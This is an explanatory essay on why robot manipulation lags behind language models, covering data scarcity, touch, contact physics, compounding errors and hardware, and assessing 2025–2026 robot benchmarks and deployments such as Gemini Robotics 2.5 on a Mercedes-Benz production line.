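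In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (*Science Robotics*, August 2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large model. By comparison, the largest set of teleoperation recordings came to about one year.

The text side of this is easy to check. Suppose someone reads 250 words a minute and never sleeps. Developers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token averages about three-quarters of a word. The reader therefore gets through about 333 tokens a minute, and in 100,000 years

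333 × 525,600 minutes × 100,000 ≈ 17.5 trillion tokens.

Potter says the biggest models train on tens of trillions of tokens, so Goldberg's figure is about right for a large model. GPT-3, which already wrote fluently in 2020, was trained on only about 300 billion tokens, or 1,700 years of reading.

The figure is much less useful as a forecast. Goldberg remarked that a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years at current rates of data collection, but those rates change. If companies recorded one year of movement in the first year and doubled the amount annually, their total would pass 100,000 years in the seventeenth year.

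An hour of reading is also hard to compare with an hour of movement. A person reads about 20,000 tokens an hour. A robot that records the positions of its 14 joints 50 times a second produces 2.5 million numbers in that time, although most of them barely differ from the ones before. So nobody can infer from the size of a language model's training text how many hours of movement a robot needs.

Goldberg expects robots to need more data than language models. On the 80,000 Hours podcast he argued that language is a single string of words from a vocabulary of about 20,000, while a hand can move in about 20 independent ways, so the possible motions outnumber the possible sentences by "many infinities". Counting possibilities only weakly supports his conclusion. If each of 20 joints can take ten positions, a sequence of 100 hand postures has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, while a 500-word text has about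 10²¹⁵⁰. Finer joint positions would raise the number for hands, but almost all of the possibilities are useless movements, just as almost all strings of words are gibberish. The amount of data robots need depends on how varied the useful movements are, which only experiments can determine.

### Moravec's paradox as a shortage of data

Physical Intelligence suggests reading Moravec's paradox as a statement about scarce data. On this view, machines do badly at a skill when programmers cannot write it down and no large record of it exists, regardless of how old the skill is.

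The data-shortage reading explains two cases better than the evolutionary one does. Recognising objects is an ancient skill, but the web is full of labelled photographs, and machines learned it early. Walking is ancient too, but robots can practise it in simulation, which Goldberg says works well for walking, flying and even backflips. Manipulation had neither photographs nor good simulations, and it lagged. However, the data-shortage reading is easy to fit afterwards, since anyone can call the data scarce wherever machines do badly. A better test is to add data, keep everything else the same, and see whether the robots improve.

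The American company Dyna Robotics did this in 2026. It trained versions of its model DYNA-2 on different amounts of video that people had filmed from their own point of view, then gave each version the same further training on robots. *ZEGO* (2026), a paper about collecting such video, reports that the average score on 14 tasks rose from 20% with 1,000 hours of video to 53% with a million. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* gives the steps between:

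| Hours of human video | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 28% |
| 100,000 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% |

More data helped, but each tenfold increase added only 11 percentage points on average. If that rate continued, Goldberg's 100,000 years (877 million hours) would bring the score to about 85%. This projection is crude, partly because averages hide sudden jumps. For example, when turning a lockbox key, the robot scored 0% with every amount of data up to 100,000 hours and 90% with a million.

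Some companies have argued that the data shortage is already over, but at least one such announcement seems to have been premature. In November 2025 the robotics company Generalist had 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation, and it wrote in a heading of *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that robotics was "no longer limited by data". Five months later it had over half a million hours and a much more reliable model, and it credited the improvement to the extra data along with better algorithms and practice.

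### Ways to get the data

Teleoperation data best matches what a robot can do because it is recorded on the robot itself, but teleoperation is also the slowest method. Goldberg told The Robot Report (*Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots*, 2025) that eight hours of work yields only eight hours of data. Potter adds that each hour occupies both a robot and a person, and that only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

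Video of people is far cheaper. Goldberg estimated that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but he did not expect computers to be able to recover precise finger movements from flat pictures in the foreseeable future. Companies have partly avoided this problem by tracking hands while filming new video. The chipmaker NVIDIA has a million hours of this kind, and O’Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, reports that it released a tenth of them in November 2026. *HumanNet* (2026) describes another million-hour collection. Paxton (2026), in *Ep#102*, notes that Lightwheel, which supplies robot data, released 100,000 hours for anyone to use. Demand is growing too. 조 (2026), in *피지컬 AI 학습비 낮출 '1인칭 영상' 가공 경쟁 본격화*, an article in South Korea's Electronic Times, reports that one American supplier of robot training data wants a video-analysis company to process at least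 7.3 million hours a year.

Human hands and robot grippers differ, so developers still have to translate between them. One approach is to alter the video so that a robot appears to be doing the task. In *HuRo* (2026), pretraining on such video raised the average completion score from 51.5% to 80.3%. The gain was largest, from 34.9% to 72.2%, when the researchers changed the conditions, for example by moving the cups the robot had to stack and adding a checkered tablecloth. *EgoScale* (2026) found steady gains from human video on robot hands with many joints. But EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) points out that the method also used matched demonstrations by people and robots, followed by more training on robots. Human video therefore reduces the need for robot recordings but doesn't remove it.

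*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) cites another group's surprising finding that human data can train a robot better than the same number of hours of robot data. This is probably because people move faster and do more varied things with their own hands than when they teleoperate a robot. Generalist makes a similar argument for the wearable devices it uses to record people's movements.

Goldberg prefers to get training data from robots already in commercial use. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has machines that sort packages in warehouses, and over four years they collected 22 years' worth of data. That was far more than any teleoperation dataset he knew of, but it all came from a narrow kind of work. He proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then using the data they collect to teach them related skills.

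| Source of data | Main advantage | Main weakness | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Records the robot's own movements | Slow, expensive, little sense of touch | About 8,800 hours in the largest set Goldberg knew of in 2025 |
| First-person video | Cheap and varied | No forces, and the wrong kind of hand | Over 1 million hours |
| Wearable devices | Fast, natural movement | Needs special equipment | Over 500,000 hours |
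| Robots at work | Real objects, and the work pays for itself | Narrow range of tasks | About 190,000 hours at Ambi |
| Simulation | Quick, and records everything | Contact may be unrealistic | Limited by computing power |
| Robots practising alone | Shows the robot the results of its own actions | Slow, causes wear, and objects need resetting | One hour per robot per hour |

The best objection to the data explanation is that people need much less data. Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson chose robot challenges that any eight-year-old can do. An eight-year-old has been awake for about 40,000 hours. DYNA-2 trained on 25 times as much video and did not become nearly as capable. Machines evidently learn less from each hour, perhaps because video doesn't record what a child feels when handling objects. But language models also need far more words than a child does, and they still learned to write.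 Inefficient learning means a machine needs more data to acquire a skill, but it doesn't make the skill impossible to learn.

EconoTimes repeats an industry expert's estimate that first-person footage costs about 100 yuan an hour to film and 500 to 700 yuan an hour to prepare. At those prices, a million hours would cost 600 to 800 million yuan, or roughly 100 million dollars, and 100,000 years would cost around 90 billion dollars. That is a huge sum for data that might still lack something important, but money could buy that much footage, and the price should fall as software takes over more of the preparation.

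### Touch

Brooks thinks most companies are collecting the wrong data. In a September 2025 essay, he looks at three fields where training large networks on examples worked very well: speech recognition, image labelling and language. In each, he argues, engineers could build on an existing way of capturing the signal so that people could hear, see or read it at another time and place. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand speech. Cameras store pictures that people can make sense of later, and writing had already divided language into reusable pieces. There is no established way to record touch, send it or play it back.

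Videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden give evidence that skilled hands depend on touch. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In another, her fingertips are anaesthetised, though she can still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles. She repeatedly fails to pick up a match, can't lift one that has fallen on the table, and goes back to straighten the matches in the box. She eventually lights one, but takes four times as long. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some detect the faint vibrations of an object that is starting to slip.

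The match video is better evidence about people than about machines, because the woman had spent her life learning to use her fingertips and lost the feeling in them without any chance to relearn. A reader of the essay pointed to another woman, born without a sense of touch, who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that nobody without touch could reach into a bag and pick out the right object by feel. He is right about the bag, but in many other tasks a wrist camera can show much of what a fingertip would feel. Holson notes that folding a towel needs little force and that the robot can see whether it has a grip.

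Another reader pointed out that sceptics of language models had made the same argument as Brooks and been wrong. The comparison weakens his argument but doesn't refute it, because a video of someone tightening a screw may look almost the same whether they use a little force or a lot.

DYNA-2's success with the lockbox key suggests that video can teach more about forceful tasks than Brooks expected. The company also trained the model on robots, so this result does not contradict his claim that video alone is insufficient.

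Brooks's more basic point, that touch goes unrecorded, is becoming less true. He describes an MIT device that fixes a robot hand about 10 centimetres from a person's own. The person moves the robot's fingers by moving their own, and sensors on the robot hand record what it touches. In 2026 the company Genesis AI went further with a glove that people can wear during ordinary work. According to Labellerr's *How GENE-26.5 Is Redefining Human-Level Robot Manipulation*, the glove tracks the fingers and has dense touch sensors, and the company's robot hand uses the same interface. Genesis and its partners have collected over 200,000 hours of data, but only part of it records touch, because it includes two kinds of ordinary video.

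A glove like this can capture and store touch, which Brooks said people had never learned to do, though it may not capture the right things. He also doubts that a policy that turns each sensor reading directly into a movement is the right thing to learn, since people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. But engineers can work on these problems, and nothing in his argument implies that they are permanent.

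### Contact

A robot crossing a room can be 10 centimetres off course and correct itself on the way, but when it picks up a glass, an error of a fraction of a millimetre may be enough to make it drop the glass.

Two fingers hold a glass by friction. If each presses with force N, and μ measures how well the fingers grip the surface, the glass stays up when

2μN ≥ mg,

where mg is its weight. A glass of water weighing 0.3 kilograms, with μ = 0.4, needs at least 3.7 newtons from each finger. If the glass is wet and μ halves, it needs 7.4. Pressing very hard would avoid slipping, but it might break the glass.

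A tiny error in finger position can cause a large error in grip force, and soft fingertips reduce that error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot aims to grip a glass with 5 newtons, and its fingertips are so hard that each extra millimetre of squeeze adds 10 newtons. If each finger stops 0.2 millimetres too early, the force drops to 3 newtons and the glass falls. With soft pads that add only 1 newton per millimetre, the same error leaves 4.8 newtons, and the robot keeps hold of the glass.

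Good motors alone do not solve this. The manufacturer Elite Robots (2026) says its arm, which Generalist used, can return to the same position within 0.02 millimetres. That is ten times finer than the error in the example, but it describes only how precisely the arm can repeat a movement. The robot still has to find out where the glass is and how slippery it is. Judging from videos, Holson guessed that robots trained on human demonstrations were precise to about 1 to 3 centimetres.

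Contact is also the main reason simulation helped walking robots sooner than it helped robot hands. A simulator has to calculate forces from the surfaces' shape, softness and friction. Goldberg explains that friction depends on microscopic variations in the surface and that small deformations matter, and engineers find both extremely hard to measure. A small error can also suddenly become a large one, because an object either sticks or slips. If the simulated friction is slightly wrong, a glass may stay in the simulated hand when a real one would fall, and a policy trained there will learn a grip that doesn't work. Walking involves contact too, but mostly between a foot and a firm floor, and a robot can correct a slightly bad step with the next one.

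In 2025 Goldberg said that simulation didn't seem to work for dexterity. By November 2026 this was too pessimistic. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca 2026) describes researchers using simulation to teach robots to align gears, connect cables and assemble small components. Docca was writing for NVIDIA, which makes simulation software, and gears are a fairly favourable case because they are rigid and engineers know their exact shape. Engineers can also vary the friction at random during practice, so that the robot has to learn a movement that works across the whole range. This helps when the true value lies within that range, but less when the simulator leaves out an effect, such as grease coming off a pan onto a sponge. Simulation will therefore probably work for rigid parts long before it works for food, wet cloth and skin.

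### Errors over many steps

A household task can involve dozens of separate actions, and one failure can ruin the whole. If a robot succeeds at each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes n steps in a row with probability pⁿ. For 100 steps,

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37 and 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.90.

If a robot can't recover from mistakes and succeeds at each step 99% of the time, it will usually fail at a task with 100 steps. To complete the task 99% of the time, it would need to succeed at about 99.99% of steps.

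Recovery changes the sum a great deal. If the robot notices and repairs a share r of its failures, the chance of completing the task becomes

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ.

A robot that succeeds at 99% of steps and repairs nine out of ten failures does as well as one that succeeds at 99.9% and repairs none. Learning to pick up a dropped spoon may be much easier than learning to drop it ten times less often. Generalist says that when its robot knocked a washer out of position in its grip, the robot could put the washer down and grasp it again, push it partly into a slot to turn it, or use its other hand.

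But the robot cannot repair every failure. It can pick up a dropped spoon, but it cannot mend a broken egg or get spilt wine out of a carpet. Such failures limit the robot, however well it recovers from others.

| Success at each step | Failures the robot can repair | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 37% |
| 99% | Half | 61% |
| 99% | Four in five | 82% |
| 99% | Nine in ten | 90% |
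| 99.9% | None | 90% |

Attempts at recovery can also do damage. Generalist warns that its robot's improvised movements are "physical actions with real consequences" and are sometimes a liability. A robot that lunges for a falling cup may knock over the bottle beside it.

One objection to this explanation is that the same arithmetic applies to language models, since a long proof or program also has many steps and one mistake can ruin it. The difference is mostly that a language model's mistakes are easier to undo. A model that writes a faulty program can restore the previous version and try again repeatedly, but a cook can't restore a burnt sauce. The formula also assumes that failures are independent, when in practice they tend to cluster. A robot that picks up a box badly will probably fold it badly too, while with a familiar box it may make no mistakes. For the same average success rate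 per step, clustering means that the robot completes more tasks than the formula predicts.

Companies can also choose work in which errors don't build up. Ambi's machines sorted over 100 million packages in 22 years of running time, or about 520 an hour. Goldberg says they drop one a few times an hour. If that means three times, they succeed with about 99.4% of packages. A robot with that success rate at each step would complete a 100-step task only about 55% of the time. Sorting avoids this problem because each package is a separate job, most parcels survive a fall, and a person can help. Long tasks with fragile objects will take longer to automate, and how much longer depends on how often mistakes are irreversible.

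### Hands, wear and practice

The human hand has about two dozen independent movements. *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) says that some robot hands now have as many as 27, but that none matches the human combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. It is difficult to fit all the necessary motors, cables and sensors into something the size of a hand. Some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into one fingertip, but according to Newman, none of these sensors can withstand heavy use.

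Industry has mostly avoided the problem. Brooks says no one has made jointed fingers that are strong, robust and long-lasting enough for real industrial use. The usual robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s, and many other robots use suction cups. Packaging has changed to suit suction cups, with soft parcels they can grab easily. Robot arms are much more reliable than fingers. Elite Robots rates its arm at an average of 100,000 hours between failures, or more than eleven years of continuous use.

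Hardware clearly stopped Physical Intelligence's robot from doing some of Holson's tasks. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it could peel an orange only with a tool, which was against the rules. Training could not have fixed either problem. But hardware can't explain all the failures. If a robot fails at a task on its own but can do it when a person steers it, its body is good enough and it needs a better policy. Simple grippers have proved capable of a great deal with better training, which suggests that hands were not the main limit on the robots of the 2010s. Hands may become the main limit as policies improve.

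Battery life limits where robots can work more than what they can do with their hands. A mobile robot that draws 500 watts from a 2-kilowatt-hour battery runs for four hours. A bigger battery lets it run longer but adds weight that its legs have to carry. Wheels make this easier, as Newman points out, although a wheeled robot can't climb stairs. A robot arm on a workbench can plug into the wall.

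A harder limit is that practice with real objects happens in real time. If one attempt at a task takes 30 seconds, a million attempts take one robot 347 days without a break. A thousand robots could finish in under nine hours, but someone would have to buy and maintain them, and reset the task after every attempt, for example by putting grease back on each pan. A language model's practice problems don't need to be reset this way, and developers can run as many attempts at once as they have chips for. Physical practice also wears out a robot's fingers and sensors.

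However, companies have to pay for this practice only once, because they can copy a trained policy to every robot with the same kind of hand, whereas each person has to learn to scrub a pan for themselves. Each robot can then keep collecting data as it works, and the company can use one robot's mistakes to improve all of them.

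## What robots trained for physical work can do

Most of the best recent results in robot manipulation come from policies that developers trained broadly and then adapted to a particular task. Many of these are vision-language-action models.

### How a vision-language-action model works

Developers start with a model trained on images and text, so it can find a sponge in a picture and has learned that sponges are for cleaning. They then train it on recordings of robots doing many different tasks. Finally, they fine-tune it by training it further on examples of the task they want it to do well.

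A model built to output words needs some way to output movements. One early solution was to treat movements as words. Suppose developers divide a joint's 180-degree range into 256 steps and give each step its own symbol. Each step is then 0.7 degrees, or 0.0123 radians. If the arm is 70 centimetres long, one step moves the hand by

700 mm × 0.0123 = 8.6 mm.

Rounding the numbers that specify a robot's movements is fine for picking up a towel but too imprecise for putting a key in a lock. Many newer models avoid the rounding by outputting the numbers directly, and they produce a short burst of movement at a time. The robot carries out some or all of the burst, takes new pictures and repeats the process, so it can correct its course.

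For longer jobs, a second model often does the planning. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) describes how Google DeepMind divides the work. A reasoning model monitors the room, chooses the next step, passes it to the vision-language-action model and checks whether it worked. Together they can handle jobs that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. The reasoning model has to detect when each step is over, because a robot that moves on too soon may let go of a mug before it reaches the table. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports 91.3% accuracy and an average error of just under a second in tests on finding the moment when something happens in a video.

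Broad training on robot movements seems to matter a great deal. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, describes a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute. The institute fine-tuned a pretrained policy for each task and compared it with policies trained on a single task. Across 1,800 attempts on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, the pretrained policy did as well or better on nearly every task.

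Pretraining also makes it easier to move a policy to a different robot. Parada writes that a smaller version of Google DeepMind's model usually needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new two-armed robot, even one with a very different shape and sensors. If each example lasts 30 seconds, that is under two hours of recording.

### Why a demonstration video proves little

A company can film a robot until something goes right. If the robot succeeds on only 30% of attempts, the chance of getting at least one good take in ten is

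1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 0.97.

Editing can also hide how slow a robot is. Rivière and Denain could not tell how long a Skild AI robot took to put earphones into their case, because the company had sped up the video by varying amounts. A home robot watered plants in a demonstration by the robot maker 1X, but it did not appear to be acting autonomously. A robot that helped build a shelf at Berkeley relied on handles made specially for the last plank, and a person put in all the screws.

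A success rate is much more informative than a video, but it depends on the number of trials. Suppose a robot succeeds in all of its n trials. The highest failure rate f that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the solution to

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05.

For 20 trials, f is 14%, so a robot that succeeds in all 20 may still fail one time in seven. It would need about 300 successes in a row to show that it fails less than 1% of the time.

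Failure rates also depend on the tasks chosen. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports a finding from Stanford's AI Index that robots fail at about 88% of household tasks. Physical Intelligence's robots failed about half the time on Holson's challenges. The tests were different, so the results don't contradict each other, and neither rate applies to robots in general.

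Rivière and Denain argue that speed matters less than it seems. They say robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but can work 20 hours a day. The longer hours only partly make up for the slowness. A robot working at a quarter of human speed would do five hours of human work in 20 hours, and it would need to reach 40% of human speed to match a person's eight-hour shift. Slowness matters less in a home, where the owner can go out while the robot works.

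A company can hide the human help its robots needed by reporting only the finished work. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, but also that people had to steer them through many unusual situations.

Rivière and Denain consider transfer to new situations the main bottleneck. They advise readers not to assume that a skill transfers unless someone has tested it. In Physical Intelligence's demonstrations with keys, for example, the robot oriented the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, probably because it had learned the position of those particular locks.

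Independent comparisons would help, but testing robots is expensive because someone has to provide the hardware and put everything back after each attempt. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends tournaments, in which people compare policies in pairs and the results are combined into a chess-style rating. Tournaments need fewer trials, but the top-rated policy may still be too unreliable to use, because the rating only shows how it compares with the others. Tournaments can also be manipulated. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* discusses an example of benchmark cheating in RoboArena, which relies on volunteers to judge the pairs. Some teams volunteered and then often left their assigned comparisons unfinished.

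### What worked by February 2026

Rivière and Denain graded 14 tasks by the best robot available for each, whatever its shape. They counted only robots that acted without human control, which excluded most factory robots because those follow a script.

| Grade | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven value | Picking varied items in warehouses; underwater inspection |
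| Pilot deployment | Real use in limited places | Delivering food; carrying a person through a building |
| Validated in the lab | Most of the skills work fairly reliably | Folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom; handling packages on a conveyor |
| Significant limits in the lab | Robots can do parts of the task, or do it badly | Connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects; cleaning a kitchen; watering plants; taking out the trash |
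| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments | Assembling furniture; cooking simple meals |

Amazon's Vulcan, a robotic warehouse arm, takes objects from storage and stows them in compartments. It can handle books, bottles and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and it calls a person when it can't manage an item. Stretch, a robot from Boston Dynamics, unloads heavy boxes from containers and appears to be faster than people. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that robots in such warehouses succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. But Vulcan barely moves and works in an area closed to people, and an employee has to bring Stretch to the right container.

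Robots fold laundry best when every item is the same. An earlier Dyna Robotics model, DYNA-1, folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a success rate of 99.4%. Dyna put its speed at about 60% of a person's. That seems generous, since the robot took about 100 seconds per napkin, which would mean that a person takes about a minute. The commercial results are more convincing. In three months, Dyna's robot folded over 200,000 towels for ten business customers, and 99% passed inspection.

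Household laundry is more varied. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans, which took its robot at least ten times as long as a person. Its model also folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home it had never been in, which is some of the best evidence that these skills transfer. An earlier model, trained in about 104 homes, put clothes in baskets and made beds in homes that were not in its training data, though it often needed more than one try.

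Physical Intelligence's robots can wipe surfaces and put away dishes in a kitchen they haven't seen before. Rivière and Denain suspect that robots handle a new room more easily than a familiar room in an unfamiliar state, for example when the dishwasher is nearly full or food has dried onto a plate. Nobody had tested this, but if they are right, it would matter to buyers, because a kitchen is in a different state after every meal.

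How well robots handle cables depends heavily on the setting. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoid robots plug connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability, even though the cables bend. But no robot has tried to connect all the cables in a computer case, where it would have little room and could not see well.

Cooking received the lowest grade, although robots can grill meat, make an omelette and cook shrimp. In the most advanced kitchen demonstrations, people had already peeled and cut the ingredients. No general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad, and none had used its existing skills to learn a new recipe from a few examples.

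### Navigation

Robots are much better at getting around than at handling things. Self-driving cars are in widespread use, and thousands of driverless trucks haul ore at remote mines. Wheeled robots have delivered restaurant meals in parts of Japan for nearly two years, and drones deliver in a few American cities. One underwater robot costs 45,000 dollars and dives to 300 metres to inspect pipes and cables, a job that would otherwise require divers or remotely operated vehicles. NASA's helicopter Ingenuity flew 72 times on Mars, where it had to fly itself because radio signals from Earth take minutes to arrive.

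Most of these robots avoid touching anything except the ground, and small errors in position rarely matter. Driving is less forgiving because one mistake can kill someone, which helps explain why driverless cars took so long to arrive. But a car can usually slow down or stop when its software is uncertain, while a robot halfway through pouring a drink can't pause without spilling it.

Robot navigation still has limits. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a battery. Wheeled delivery robots sometimes get stuck in the middle of the road, and the delivery services work only in small areas. Even so, navigation is no longer an example of Moravec's paradox, because people now pay for robots that navigate unaided.

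### Holson's household challenges

Benjie Holson's "Robot Olympics" is a useful test because the company that attempted it did not choose the tasks. He set five categories, with a bronze, silver and gold task in most of them, and tried to pick things that robots of the time could not do. Physical Intelligence attempted them in December 2025 by fine-tuning its latest model. It completed the gold task in three categories and the silver task in the other two:

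| Category | Best task completed | Why it is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Whole body | Going through a self-closing door (gold) | The robot has to hold the door open while it passes |
| Laundry | Turning a sock inside out (silver) | The gripper is a poor shape for the job |
| Tools | Unlocking a lock with a key (gold) | The robot has to turn the key round in its grip |
| Fingertips | Using a dog-waste bag (silver) | The robot has to separate the edges of a thin bag |
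| Wet and slippery | Cleaning a greasy pan (gold) | The robot has to handle water, grease and a wet sponge |

Physical Intelligence thinks making a peanut butter sandwich, the silver task with tools, was harder than using a key. The robot has to scoop the peanut butter, spread it with light pressure, and put the sandwich together.

The robots were less reliable than the medals suggest, with an average success rate of only 52%. But the company put little effort into the tasks. Most of the work was collecting examples, which took under nine hours for most tasks, and the company did not use its methods for improving a policy through practice. Those few hours were enough only because the robot already had more basic skills, which the company's comparison model lacked.

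Holson said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected using a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensing, but Physical Intelligence's robots, which have none, evidently learned to do both by sight, at least sometimes. This counts against Brooks's view that dexterity depends on touch, but it doesn't refute him, because the robots failed about half the time and touch might have prevented some of those failures.

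The robot that opened a lock with a key also shows how far such results are from general skill. It was about five times slower than a person, and no one demonstrated it on a lock it had not practised with.

### Gemini Robotics 2 and 2.5

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, could control a whole humanoid robot, including its legs. It made Apollo 2, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik, walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it in a bin on a low shelf. But it succeeded in picking objects up off the floor only 45.7% of the time, according to *Google dévoile Gemini Robotics 2, une IA pour robot humanoïde* (Lellouche, 2026).

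Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives success rates for Gemini Robotics 2 with five-fingered hands, which have 22 independent movements. The model unscrewed a light bulb on 92% of attempts but screwed one in on only 36%, probably because a bulb already in its socket is lined up with the thread, while a robot screwing one in has to find the thread first. It tied a trash bag on 44% of attempts and sealed a plastic bag on 40%. With two-fingered grippers on a different robot, it reached 89.6% on precise insertion and 74.2% on general picking and placing. The tasks differ, so these rates don't fairly compare the two kinds of hand, but extra fingers evidently don't make a robot dexterous if its policy can't control them well.

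Google DeepMind released version 2.5 less than four months later, on November 10, and tested it on over 200 tasks. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists some of the results:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
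| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweeping litter into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

The new model was also 20% to 30% faster. These are large gains for so short a time, but the scores of zero should be interpreted carefully. Gemini Robotics 2 had scored 32% on a dustpan task in July, so either the task or the earlier model in this comparison was different. A company that chooses which results to show will also tend to choose tasks where the new model improved most.

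Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 fails to fold trousers three times out of five, so it does not have the "human-level dexterity" that its product page advertises. The model does worst with cloth and sweeping, where the material keeps changing shape or scattering, and best with tongs and a rigid lid.

Google DeepMind also used one of its general-purpose models, Gemini 4 Argon, to ease robots' shortage of practice. According to 智东西, Argon builds a simulated copy of a real scene and generates thousands of variations for the robot to practise on. It also analyses videos of failed attempts and suggests what went wrong, and the team tests the proposed fix in simulation and on real robots. If this works well, progress in language models will speed up robotics, and the gap between the two will close sooner than the history of robotics suggests.

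### What 96% means on a production line

Google DeepMind, Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz tested the Apollo 2 robot, running Gemini Robotics 2.5, on working production lines at Kecskemét in Hungary and Sindelfingen in Germany. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the robot took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them into containers in the order the line would need them, succeeding 96% of the time.

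Suppose that each bracket counts as one attempt, that the robot handles one every 30 seconds, and that each car needs ten. All of these are assumptions, and the results at different success rates would be:

| Success rate per part | Failures in an eight-hour shift | Sets of ten with no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 38 | 66% |
| 99% | 10 | 90% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 99% |

If the 96% figure refers to individual parts, the robot makes a mistake every 12 or 13 minutes, and a third of the cars have a fault in their set of ten parts. If it refers to complete sets, the robot gets 99.6% of individual parts right, which is close to what warehouse robots achieve.

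How much work a failure creates depends on whether the robot notices it, which a success rate doesn't measure. If the robot drops a bracket and asks for help, and a worker needs a minute to sort it out, one worker could look after about ten robots. If it puts the wrong bracket in the container without noticing, somebody has to find the mistake before the part reaches the car, and checking every container might take as long as filling it.

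凤凰网科技 points out that the companies did not publish the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the pace of the line. If the robot succeeded in 48 out of 50 attempts, its long-run success rate could plausibly be from 86% to 99%. If it succeeded in 480 out of 500, the range would be about 94% to 97%. Without the pace, outsiders also cannot work out whether the robot is cheaper than a person.

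The trial is good evidence of modest transfer. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said a few weeks of further training had greatly improved the model and that its performance dropped only slightly on the real lines. Cardenas sells the robot, but his claim is plausible because the job is well suited to it. Brackets are rigid and hard to break, a factory can keep the bins in the same place, and each part is a separate job, advantages that a household robot would not have.

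### Robots for the home

Homes already have millions of autonomous vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers, but these robots do not handle objects. Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would find a large market at around $20,000. 1X offers its humanoid, Neo, at that price or for $500 a month, but as of February 2026 no robot had shown that reliability at both jobs in ordinary homes. A home robot's price is therefore poor evidence of what it can do, and a buyer would need to know how often a person has to take over the controls.

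Safety will also hold back robots that work near people. Gemini Robotics 2.5 adjusts its movements to avoid hazards while it works, and 智东西 reports that this raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 43% when people were nearby. An improvement that large implies that the robot often failed to work safely around people without these adjustments.

### Which skills still fit the paradox

Moravec's paradox no longer applies to recognising objects, walking or driving, or to picking up varied items in a warehouse that the owner can arrange to suit the robot. Folding towels is nearly another exception, since businesses can already pay for robots to do it, though the robots are slower than people.

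Skills such as using a key or serving with tongs are harder to classify. Moravec compared the machines of 1988 unfavourably with a one-year-old, but no one-year-old can unlock a door or clean a greasy pan. The best robots can now do many such things after a few hours of examples, but they mostly lack the ability to transfer the skill to other objects and places. People do this without thinking, so someone who has learned to use one key can use almost any key.

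Cooking a meal, assembling furniture and cleaning up an unfamiliar kitchen still fit the paradox well. They combine many skills, the objects vary, and some mistakes cannot be undone. Ordinary adults do all of these tasks, but in autumn 2026, when AI systems were proving new theorems, no robot could reliably fold a pair of trousers. However, so much changed between July and November that a robot's failure at a particular household task in 2026 is weak evidence that robots will still fail at it a few years later.

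## Language models put in control of robots

The best robots of early 2026 ran policies that developers had trained on recorded robot movements. That autumn, researchers began putting general-purpose language models in control of robots without fine-tuning them for the task. These models should have failed if skilled movement requires something that a machine cannot get from text, images and computer work.

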